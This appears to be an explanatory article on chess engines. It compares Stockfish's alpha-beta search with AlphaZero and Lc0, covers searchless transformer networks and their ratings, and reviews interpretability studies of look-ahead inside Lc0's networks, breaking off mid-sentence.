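In an alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5, so searching 25,000 times as many positions adds about six plies. Reductions and pruning make the real gain larger. The extra depth lets Stockfish calculate tactics that Lc0's network has to recognise, while Lc0 can judge features of a position that would take too many moves to calculate. Hardware also limits how far the two designs can be combined, because graphics processors are fastest when they evaluate many positions together, but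 in alpha-beta search the choice of the next position depends on the score of the last one.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes two games between Lc0 and Stockfish in which Lc0 evaluated the position more accurately. In one, Lc0 was losing but set up a fortress and drew. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3, which normally means a near-certain win, for more than 100 moves. A similar Lc0 network gave the position a 76 percent chance of a draw without any search. In the other game, Lc0 pushed a pawn to b4 and trapped a white rook on b3. Stockfish did not score White as worse until several moves later. Removing the white pawn on b2, which let the rook escape, cut the network's probability for the pawn push from 37 to 5 percent, so the network had not simply learned to favour that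 move. Monroe and Chalmers chose these positions because they favoured Lc0, so the examples show that Stockfish has this weakness but not how often it matters.

The Stockfish developers face the same trade-off between speed and judgement whenever they change the network. In August 2026 they adopted a slightly slower network because its better judgement outweighed the lost speed in long games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026). In very fast games, the old network's extra speed might have mattered more.

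### The AlphaZero matches

The conditions of AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish drew immediate criticism. Each side had one minute per move. Stockfish 8 ran on 64 threads with one gigabyte of memory for its transposition table, and AlphaZero ran on a machine with four TPUs. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that this version of Stockfish was a year old and that its developers had hardly tested it with so many threads. In his statement, reproduced by Pineta in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, he added that the fixed time per move made Stockfish's time management useless, although the developers had worked hard on its method for deciding when to spend longer on a move. Most competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game, as The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported.

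The small transposition table was another problem. A participant in the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that Stockfish, searching 70 million positions a second and storing about ten bytes for each, would overwrite the whole table roughly every second. It would lose most of the results it could have reused during a one-minute search.

DeepMind answered most of these objections with a second match, played in early 2018 and published that December. According to ChessBase, Stockfish had 44 threads on 44 processor cores, a 32-gigabyte hash table, and endgame tablebases. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost 6.

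By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's first score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, and its second, 57.45 percent, to about 52. Better conditions for Stockfish therefore seem to have halved AlphaZero's lead, although ChessBase described the second result as roughly the same as the first, a lead of 104 Elo points.

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaZero in ways that favoured Stockfish. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. It won matches that started from common human openings and from the openings of a 2016 engine championship. It also beat the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) noted that the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White. To avoid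 playing the same game repeatedly against a fixed book, AlphaZero had to vary its opening moves, which led to some losses.

The objection about hardware is harder to settle. Stockfish could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero was designed for them, so no machine would have suited both equally. DeepMind also never released AlphaZero, so others could not test it against later engines.

These matches could not show why AlphaZero won, because it differed from Stockfish in evaluation, search and hardware. Silver and colleagues concluded that the result called into question the belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess. A clearer answer came over the next few years, when Stockfish's developers changed its evaluation but kept its search and hardware.

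### After AlphaZero

Lc0 gave the public an engine that worked like AlphaZero. It soon competed with Stockfish in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament series in which each season ends with a 100-game Superfinal between the two best engines. Lc0 won the Season 17 final in 2020. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler judged the engines extremely close in strength but found that Lc0 had more types of position in which it could cause Stockfish problems with White. These included structures from the King's Indian, the Benoni and the French, openings in which the central pawns often block each other and plans take many moves. Stockfish, which still used a hand-written evaluation, won the rematch a few months later by 53.5 to 46.5, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*.

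Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official version with NNUE. Its developers reported that it won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11, where a pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers put the gain at about 130 Elo points, which corresponds to a score of 68 percent. Stockfish 12 kept the alpha-beta search, so most of this gain must have come from learned judgement. The gain suggests that evaluation quality accounted for much of AlphaZero's advantage in 2018, and that MCTS was not essential. Better judgement can also replace some search. In 2024, the Stockfish developers estimated that version 17 could match the quality of version 14 in a sixth of the time.

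Lc0's main advance was its move in 2022 from a convolutional network, the kind AlphaZero used, to a transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring squares, so it takes several layers to connect a bishop on a1 with a rook on h8. In the transformer described by Monroe and colleagues, every layer can connect any two squares, and the network learns which connections matter in each kind of position. In matches of 2,000 games, an Lc0 with a transformer of 191 million parameters beat one with a convolutional network of about the same size by 105 to 112 Elo points. The lead was similar whether the engine had time for about 160,000 or 640,000 simulations per game.

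### Current standings

Lc0 won TCEC Cup 11, Swiss 6 and Swiss 7 using transformer networks. In the Cup, a knockout tournament, it beat Stockfish in the final. The Swiss events are a less direct comparison of the two because each engine plays many opponents. In Swiss 7, Lc0 finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17, but the two drew their match, and Stockfish dropped points by failing to beat weaker engines, according to Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*.

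Stockfish has been ahead since then. It won both Swiss events and both Cups between April 2025 and January 2026, with Lc0 second each time. It has also won all twelve TCEC Superfinals since Season 18. Lc0 was the opponent in Seasons 23 to 28, scoring 41.5, 48, 48, 43, 41.5 and 42.5 out of 100 (Blass, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*).

In Season 29, which ended in April 2026, Lc0 missed the final. Stockfish beat Reckless 59 to 41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Reckless is a newer alpha-beta engine with its own small neural evaluation. Another participant in the forum thread noted that Lc0 had scored 50 percent against Stockfish in the division that decided the finalists. Blass gave this little weight because the two had played only a few games.

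The number of wins in these matches depends heavily on the openings. The African Chess Confederation says that top engines would draw too often from balanced positions, so the organisers choose openings that clearly favour one side, and the engines take turns playing that side. In the final, 81 of the 100 games were draws in Season 14, compared with 36 in Season 29. Part of the increase in decisive games is therefore due to the choice of openings.

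Rating lists show a larger gap between Stockfish and Lc0 than the tournaments do. On 19 April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Lc0 3444 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, a long-running volunteer project (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*). With a 208-point lead, Stockfish would be expected to score 77 percent against Lc0, but it scored 57.5 percent in their 2025 TCEC Superfinal, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. Hardware is a likely reason, since Lc0 depends on powerful graphics processors, which TCEC provides. The two results also come from different opponents, openings and time limits.

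Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*, 2026). Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, equivalent to scoring about 56 percent against it.

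## How well can a network play without searching?

Stockfish and Lc0 combine search and judgement, so their tournament results don't show how strong the judgement would be alone. Ruoss and colleagues tested this in 2024 with transformers that play without searching. Later researchers have reused the experiment's puzzles and rating scale, so most results on searchless play can be traced back to it.

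### Learning from Stockfish's scores

The ChessBench dataset contains about 530 million different positions from 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023. Stockfish 16 scored every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another.

The researchers converted each score, c, in hundredths of a pawn, into a chance of winning:

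win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A one-pawn lead becomes 59 percent, a three-pawn lead becomes 75 percent, and every forced mate counts as 100 percent. The researchers then divided the range from 0 to 100 into 128 equal intervals and trained the network to predict which one a score falls into.

They compared three prediction targets, each of which gives a way to choose a move:

- Action values: the network receives a position and one legal move, and predicts Stockfish's score for that move. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted score.
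- State values: the network receives only a position and predicts its score. The program makes each legal move in turn, has the network score the new position, and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
- Behavioural cloning: the network predicts which move Stockfish liked best, and the program plays the most probable one. This makes it a policy network.

Among small networks trained on the same games, the action-value network was 235 Elo points stronger than the state-value network and 492 points stronger than the cloning network. It had more training examples, because a position with 30 legal moves supplies 30 action values but only one state value. When the researchers gave each network 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value networks were equally strong, so the extra data explains the difference between them. The cloning network was still about 250 points weaker,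 probably because its examples gave only the best move and didn't show how good the other moves were.

The largest network had 270 million parameters and learned action values. It could not have relied on memory, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and only 1.33 percent of the test puzzles started from a position in the training data. But it learned from a huge amount of search. Goldberg (2024), in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, estimated that Stockfish can examine about 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds. At that rate, Stockfish would have examined nearly four quadrillion positions to produce the 15.3 billion scores.

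### What search adds

The largest network had Lichess ratings of 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots, and it solved 95.4 percent of the 10,000 test puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues compared it with other programs in a tournament with 400 games between each pair, setting the scale so that the network's rating stayed at 2299. They entered AlphaZero and an Lc0 network called T82 in three modes each.

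| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value of each position one ply away | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Lc0 (T82) | Policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Lc0 (T82) | Value of each position one ply away | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Lc0 (T82) | Search with 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
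| Largest transformer | Predicted score of each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The AlphaZero and Lc0 rows show most clearly what search adds, because the network is the same with and without it. A search of 400 simulations added 478 points to AlphaZero's value mode and 440 to Lc0's, enough to score about 93 percent against the same network without the search. This search is tiny by match standards, since Lc0 finishes it in a fiftieth of a second at 20,000 positions a second.

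Better training can replace a small search. T82's policy was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, and T82's value mode came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with that search. But the network's advantage without search over older programs does not extend to newer ones, because T82 with the same search is far stronger than T82 without it.

The largest transformer remained 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had produced its training scores, so it would score about 9 percent against it. More accurate training scores would probably not have helped much. In a test with a small network, giving Stockfish ten times as long per move to produce them left puzzle accuracy almost unchanged. Larger networks played better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size again added only 40. At that rate, the network would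 need to be about a thousand times larger to match Stockfish, although three networks are weak evidence for a trend. Ruoss and colleagues thought that closing the gap might require a different design instead.

Players of National Master strength and above reviewed the network's games and found its style aggressive, with frequent sacrifices for long-term pressure. In most of its losses to bots, a single tactical mistake decided the game. In one game it captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop, and White replied by moving a pawn to g4, which trapped the bishop and won it. A search of a few plies would have found this reply.

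### Repetition and won positions

The network receives a text description of the current position, which includes a counter for the fifty-move rule but no earlier positions. So it cannot tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers added a check that sets a move's score to 50 percent if it would complete a third repetition. The check applies only to that final move, so an opponent can still steer the game towards a forced repetition. Goldberg pointed out that a player who knew of this weakness could use it to escape a lost position.

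The network also plays aimlessly when it is winning easily. The conversion formula puts every lead above about 13 pawns in the top interval, along with every forced mate, so the training scores don't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In one game, a smaller version of the network chose the longer mate. This would do no harm if the network followed its plan through, but it starts afresh on every move and may switch to another winning plan each time. Goldberg gave the example of two rooks against a lone king, a textbook win in which nearly every move keeps the win, so the network could move its rooks around indefinitely. Each extra move is also another chance to make a mistake.

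To fix this, the researchers used Stockfish. When the network's five best moves all score above 99 percent and Stockfish agrees, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish prefers. Goldberg objected that the finished program does use search. Goldberg is right, but the fix applies only when the game is already won, so it cannot explain how the network reached a winning position. The fix matters more for the program's rating, because turning a win into a draw loses half a point.

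### The dispute over Lc0, and stronger networks

The blog post *Contra "Grandmaster-level chess without search"* (2024) objected that the result might not be new, because the researchers had compared their network with AlphaZero and ignored Lc0. Lc0's BT4 network, playing from its policy alone, was 547 to 628 points stronger than the older Lc0 networks closest to AlphaZero. The post added about 600 points to AlphaZero's policy rating at the time, 1620, and estimated that BT4 would reach about 2220 by policy and 2400 by value.

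The Lc0 project also responded, in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). It tested its own networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles and took DeepMind's scores from DeepMind's paper. With 1,000 puzzles, the margin of error is more than a percentage point, which is too wide to rank networks that all solve around 95 percent.

In the conference version of the paper, which includes the T82 results in the table above, Ruoss and colleagues acknowledged that Lc0's networks play better than theirs without search. They replied that the Lc0 project aims for maximum strength, while they wanted to find out whether ordinary supervised training could approximate a search algorithm. That answer is reasonable, since a public dataset and controlled comparisons of training targets are useful whichever network is strongest. But the critics were right that the 2895 rating was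 not the limit of searchless play, even in 2024.

Papers use several Lc0 networks, and their results are easy to mix up. Ruoss and colleagues described T82 as convolutional, with 768 filters and 15 blocks. This is probably a mistake, because Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe a T82 network with the same dimensions as a transformer of about 109 million parameters. They also conclude that BT4 is Leela-CF, the network that Monroe and colleagues tested, because the two have the same dimensions and puzzle accuracy. Monroe and Chalmers had earlier tested a larger network, CF-240M.

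| Network | Type and parameters | Policy only | Value of each position one ply away |
|---|---|---|---|
| T82 | Transformer, about 109 million | 2292 (88.6% of puzzles) | 2418 (95.9%) |
| Leela-CNN | Convolutional, 195 million | 2096 (82.1%) | 2168 (92.5%) |
| CF-240M | Transformer, 243 million | 2347 (93.5%) | 2385 (97.6%) |
| Leela-CF (BT4) | Transformer, 191 million | 2374 (93.5%) | 2466 (97.2%) |

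All these ratings use the same reference point, 2299 for the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, but the networks faced different opponents, so small differences between papers mean little. For example, the rating of AlphaZero's policy rose from 1620 to 1777 between versions of the same paper, although the reference point did not change. With the later figure, the blog post's calculation would have given about 2377 for BT4's policy, almost exactly what Monroe and colleagues measured.

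Leela-CF and the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues played in the same tournament. Leela-CF's value mode was 167 Elo points stronger than the transformer, equivalent to a score of 72 percent, and used about a third of the computation. Its policy mode was 75 points stronger than the transformer and used less than a fiftieth of the computation.

Part of the reason is how each network represents the board. The older transformer reads the position as a line of text and gives less weight to connections between characters that are far apart. The corner squares a1 and h8 are almost at opposite ends of that line, although a bishop can travel between them in one move. Leela-CF's adaptable connections between squares avoid this problem. In a test on networks of 4 million parameters, they added 83 Elo points compared with a simple fixed encoding. The two large networks also trained on different data,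 with Leela-CF using Lc0's self-play searches and game results, so the design explains only part of the gap.

### Accuracy falls as mates get longer

Forced mates test how well a network judges positions without searching, because longer mates require more calculation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested BT4's policy on 20,000 Lichess puzzles for each mate length up to four moves and 5,000 for mates in five. Miłosz and colleagues repeated the test, accepting any move that kept the forced mate.

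| Moves to mate | Solved, Lin and colleagues | Solved, Miłosz and colleagues | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer puzzles give the network more chances to go wrong, but that explains little of the decline. If BT4 found every move 99.6 percent of the time, it would still solve 98 percent of mates in five. The last column estimates how often BT4 finds the first move. After the first move of a mate in four, a mate in three remains, so dividing the solve rate for mates in four (77.2 percent) by the rate for mates in three (92.6 percent) gives a rough first-move accuracy of 83 percent. The estimate assumes that the remaining position is a typical mate in three. By this measure, BT4 misses the first move of a mate in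 five about a quarter of the time.

The two studies differ most on mates in five. Lichess groups longer mates with them, and Miłosz and colleagues removed the longer ones, so their 58.0 percent is the better figure for mates in exactly five.

Without search, a network can miss even a mate in one. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined, White could mate by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4's policy gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. A program that checked the position after each legal move would be certain to find the mate, because checkmate can be identified from the rules alone.

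### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Lc0's networks learn to imitate a search, but a searchless network needs the move that works best when no search will follow. It also reaches positions that a searching player would have avoided. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both problems by having BT4 play 1,024 games against itself at once, without search, and adjusting it after every ply. The adjustment depended on

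advantage = (1 − v′) − v

where v is the player's expected score before the move and v′ is the opponent's expected score after it. If a player expects 0.50 and the opponent then expects 0.42, the advantage is 0.08, and training makes the move more likely. A penalty discouraged the network from dropping moves that the original BT4 had rated as promising. Without any such restraint, the network put 99.9 percent of its probability on a single sequence of opening moves.

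Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent after 2,000 adjustments, which covered about two million moves. Two versions of the method gained 12 and 17 rating points, each with a margin of error of about 8. The researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of many settings, so some of these small gains may be luck.

For comparison, the researchers trained BT4 directly on puzzle solutions for the same number of steps. Its accuracy rose to 96.8 percent overall, and from 60 to 68 percent on puzzles rated 2400 or higher. But its playing strength fell by 258 points, and it scored 22 percent in 1,000 games against the original. Another version, which received a reward for spreading its probability over all legal moves, solved as many puzzles as the best self-play versions but did not become any stronger. When the researchers increased that reward, the network still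 solved 83 percent of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games.

The researchers attributed the puzzle-trained network's collapse to learning from a fixed set of positions instead of positions from its own games. A likely mechanism, which the study did not test, is that every puzzle contains a winning move but most game positions do not, so the network may have learned to play forcing moves even when they don't win. Whatever the cause, puzzle accuracy is a limited measure of playing strength. The largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues solved almost exactly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its rating was 171 points lower.

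The self-play training mostly corrected near misses. The right move was BT4's second choice in 71 percent of the positions where it had chosen wrongly. Training corrected about 41 percent of the errors in which the right move already had a probability above 0.3. It corrected none of the 390 in which that probability was below 0.05, because the network almost never played those moves and so could not learn that they worked. A tree search can eventually try a move that the policy rates as unlikely, but without search the network cannot test such a move before playing.

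### Does scoring every legal move count as search?

The blog post called AlphaZero's value mode "technically a search process", and Monroe and Chalmers describe the same method as emulating a search of depth one. That description fits programs that make each legal move and evaluate the resulting position, but it fits the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues less well. Their program uses the rules to list the legal moves, but it never generates the next position, because the network receives only the current position and the name of a move.

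The distinction seems to make little difference to strength. With equal amounts of training data, the state-value network, which evaluates the next position, was no stronger than the action-value network. The two methods also need similar amounts of computation, with one evaluation for every legal move. In the researchers' timing tests, T82's value mode took 117 milliseconds per position, as long as its 400-simulation search, because the program evaluated the moves one at a time, while its policy mode took 4 milliseconds.

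The strictest test therefore uses the policy alone, which requires running the network once, without listing future positions. Leela-CF reached a rating of 2374 this way, higher than the transformer that started the argument. So a network can play strongly without search, even if comparing positions one move ahead counts as search. A network may still look ahead within its own layers, but that is a separate question from whether the program searches.

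### Is it grandmaster level?

Ruoss and colleagues based the grandmaster label on the 2895 blitz rating that their largest network earned in 174 games against people on Lichess. The blog post conceded that a human with that rating would almost certainly be a grandmaster. But FIDE awards the title for slow games played over the board, and the network does the same calculation whether it has three minutes or two hours. Human opponents play better with more time, so the network's relative strength should fall in longer games.

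Goldberg objected that the network makes mistakes a grandmaster would not, such as forgetting that a position had already occurred twice or failing to finish a win with two rooks. The researchers added that the claim held only against humans, and that opponents who played the network repeatedly might find weaknesses because its moves hardly vary.

It is still unclear whether stronger networks play at grandmaster level without searching. Lin and colleagues call BT4 grandmaster-level and report that it won all five games against a player rated above 2100. A player rated 2400 would expect to score 85 percent against someone rated 2100 and, if there were no draws, would win five in a row about 44 percent of the time. A master weaker than a grandmaster could therefore quite plausibly get the same result. Miłosz and colleagues deliberately write "master" for this reason. They note that online ratings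 run higher than over-the-board ratings for equally strong players, and that nobody has tested these networks in classical games.

The evidence supports only the claim that the network of Ruoss and colleagues performed like a grandmaster in online blitz against people. It was rated 2299 against bots and tended to lose games through a single tactical blunder, which suggests that it would not play at grandmaster level against opponents who calculate well and have time to do so.

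## Does a network that plays without search look ahead internally?

BT4's policy solves more than 90 percent of mates in three without generating any future positions. A person usually solves such puzzles by calculating. A network might do something similar within its layers, or it might recognise the kind of position in which a certain move tends to win.

One puzzle shows the difference. White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network could arrive at the knight move in three ways:

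- **Shape-based heuristics:** it has learned that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the pieces stand like this.
- **Look-ahead:** it works out the rook move to h4 and uses that information to choose the knight move.
- **Search:** it also works out where other first moves lead, and it compares the results.

All three explanations predict the right answer, so puzzle scores cannot distinguish them. If the network looks ahead, it should also hold information about the rook move while it chooses the knight move, and damaging that information should make the knight move less likely. If it searches, its choice should also depend on rival lines and the opponent's replies. Shape-based heuristics are the hardest to exclude, because a detailed enough pattern also has to include whether the rook can reach h4. Unfamiliar combinations should help to test for them, since following the moves would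 still work there but a stored pattern would not.

### Traces of a future move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for such information in T82, the Lc0 transformer with 109 million parameters, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). T82 keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates it in each of 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. A head has a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much information one square takes from the other.

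The researchers wanted puzzles that simple heuristics would not solve. They started with 900,000 from Lichess and removed any in which a tiny Lc0 network (390,000 parameters) gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 percent. To ensure that there was one clear line to look for, they also required T82 to give each of those moves at least 50 percent and the tiny network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 percent) remained. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver had sacrificed a piece there. In the original set, the figure was 47 percent.

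Their main method was activation patching. For each puzzle they made a spoiled copy by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that ruined the winning move for T82 but hardly affected the tiny network. They then ran T82 on the original puzzle, replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the spoiled copy, and let the run finish. If the winning move became less likely, the replaced activations had held information the network needed.

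They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. The important square was the one where the player's next move would land, h4 in the example. Patching this follow-up square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square they had altered and the one where the first move landed, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50 percent to 37 percent.

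The effect also moved through the network in a sensible order. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the follow-up square in the middle ones, and the first move's landing square at the end, where the network outputs its move. Head L12H12 in layer 12 seems to carry much of the information from the follow-up square to the first move's square. In 30 percent of the puzzles, the attention weight for that pair of squares was the largest of the head's 4,096. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In the minority of puzzles where the opponent replied on a different square, zeroing the other weights had the larger effect, so the head probably does another job there.

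The researchers also found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the follow-up square. In the example, this would hide what a rook on h4 attacks. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

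Finally, they trained a probe, a small function that tries to read a fact from the activations. It scored each square y as a possible follow-up square:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c

Here h_y is the list of activations for square y, h_1 is the list for the square where the first move lands, and U, V and c are learned when the probe is trained. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15 percent of the time on a copy of T82 with random parameters, so the probe's accuracy depended on what T82 had learned.

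A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that removing the direction the probe had found often damaged T82's play, but so did other changes to the activations. The team also couldn't use the probe to push the network towards a different move they had chosen. The patching and head experiments are stronger evidence because they altered the network and the damage appeared where it should if the network looks ahead. However, some of the filtered puzzles showed no effect.

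### More distant moves and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh plies, the player's third and fourth moves. A probe read the landing square of the seventh ply more accurately than it did in a random network, but its accuracy was low. In most types of five-ply puzzle, patching the landing square of the fifth ply weakened the first move.

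How much a future square mattered depended on the pattern of captures. The effect was strong when the opponent had just captured the piece the player moved, moderate when the opponent replied elsewhere, and weak when the player's next move was a recapture. Cruz found roughly the same order at different points in a sequence, and L12H12 followed it too. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several distances rather than relying on a collection of unrelated patterns. But the mechanism is not universal. L12H12 mattered most in puzzles that end in mate, the neighbouring head L12H17 mattered more in those that don't, and in some types of three-ply puzzle no single head had a strong effect.

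Cruz looked for search inside the T82 network using 609 puzzles with two good first moves. T82 gave each of these moves a probability of about 50 percent. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz concluded that the network considers several lines at once.

The result fits that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the network compares where the lines lead. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so when one of two equally likely moves becomes less likely, the other becomes more likely. This would happen even if the network scored each first move by its own follow-up and never compared the two moves.

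Other evidence suggests that candidate moves are scored separately. Lin and colleagues traced the parts of BT4 that most affected each of its two highest-rated moves in a position. The two sets overlapped by about 7 percent, and by only 1.6 percent when BT4 strongly favoured one move. In those positions, removing a part that supported one move changed later parts supporting the same move by 67 percent on average, but parts supporting the other move by only 1.8 percent. In Cruz's two-line puzzles, L12H12 also appeared to carry information within each line but not between the lines.

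A network that scores its moves side by side and plays the best one is choosing among alternatives. Minimax also requires choosing the opponent's best reply, and there is little evidence that networks do this. Probes can read the opponent's moves from T82's activations, but neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that patching a reply's own square had much effect on the first move. A network that used minimax could show the same result, because hiding a good reply does not make the first move look worse.

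The most suggestive evidence for search is an informal test that Jenner described to Filan. The team set up positions with two ways to force mate. When they blocked one in the activations, the network's evaluation stayed high, and when they blocked both, it dropped. A search would give this result, because one winning line is enough. But they tried only a few positions and never published the test. In a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Jenner wrote that T82 probably does compare lines sometimes, but claimed only that it looks ahead. A network could also look ahead without search by following one promising line and falling back on a safe move if the line fails.

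### Patterns several moves long

In a comment on the post, the LessWrong user p.b. accepted the measurements but not the interpretation, arguing that T82 could have learned multi-move patterns. The network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8 and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. With more examples, it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. The output of such a network also depends on whether h4 is available, so patching h4 would hurt it as much as it would hurt a network that looks ahead.

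Jenner saw no sharp line between pattern recognition and look-ahead. A pattern might apply only to one arrangement of pieces, to its mirror image as well, to all rook mates on the h-file, or to every rook mate, and if it is broad enough it becomes a general method. Jenner placed T82 somewhere in the middle and pointed out that the same heads work across a wide range of positions. p.b. considered breadth irrelevant, because look-ahead means being able to follow a forcing line to a mate unlike any in training and be almost certain of it.

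In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), p.b. tested this idea with composed chess problems, which differ from the positions that arise in games. After collecting 193,704 problems and discarding those with altered rules or faulty solutions, p.b. kept 1,895 in which White has only one winning move. The Lc0 network found the first move in slightly more than half of them, but three results suggested that it had not calculated the win:

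- It found the first move of longer mates more often than that of shorter ones.
- It gave White a winning chance of about 40 percent in the mates it solved and about 30 percent in those it missed, and the length of the mate made little difference.
- When White was far behind in material, the average winning chance fell to about zero, even in problems where the network chose the right move.

A player who had found a forced mate would be close to certain of winning, whatever the material. Jenner replied that many of these problems were probably so hard that the network had chosen a natural-looking first move without finding the idea behind it. Jenner said this was why the original study had discarded puzzles that a weak network could guess. p.b. objected that choosing puzzles this way would invite complaints that the test was rigged against the network.

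The winning chances are the strongest part of p.b.'s case, though they show only that the network usually fails to calculate these problems. The result on length is weaker because, as p.b. acknowledged, composers of long problems have less need to hide the first move. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, BT4's accuracy falls steadily as mates get longer. p.b. would expect this decline from a network that calculates, but pattern recognition would also produce it, because long patterns are rarer in training.

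In the earlier discussion, p.b. had proposed a sharper experiment. A network would learn to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, with one tactical theme left out of the mate examples but kept in the move examples. A network that follows its own predicted moves should still recognise the mate at the end, whereas one that relies on stored patterns would never have connected the theme with mate. Jenner expected the network to recognise mates that use a narrow omitted theme but was unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. Neither ran the experiment. Cruz later conceded that the patching and probing methods could not distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

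### Correct moves that the last layers discard

Even if a network does look ahead, it may not play the move it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each layer of T82 straight to its policy output to get the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In a tournament among the resulting policies, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the complete network.

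In some puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move but the complete network played another move. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648, compared with 23,601 that T82 solved. They also required T82 to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the first had been played, so the network could finish the combination but not start it. About 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent T82 played a quiet move instead.

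A middle layer might have preferred the winning move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The follow-up square again had an unusually large effect. Setting the weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and in 62 percent it mattered more than the head's other 4,095 weights together. Probes found the follow-up square with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. The network therefore seems to look ahead in these positions, but later processing overrides the result. In 63 percent of forgotten puzzles the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final processing step, which works on each square separately, must have displaced it.

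The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe moves. To measure it, they used four hand-written terms from Stockfish 8: the safety of each king and the threats made by each side. For each layer they calculated

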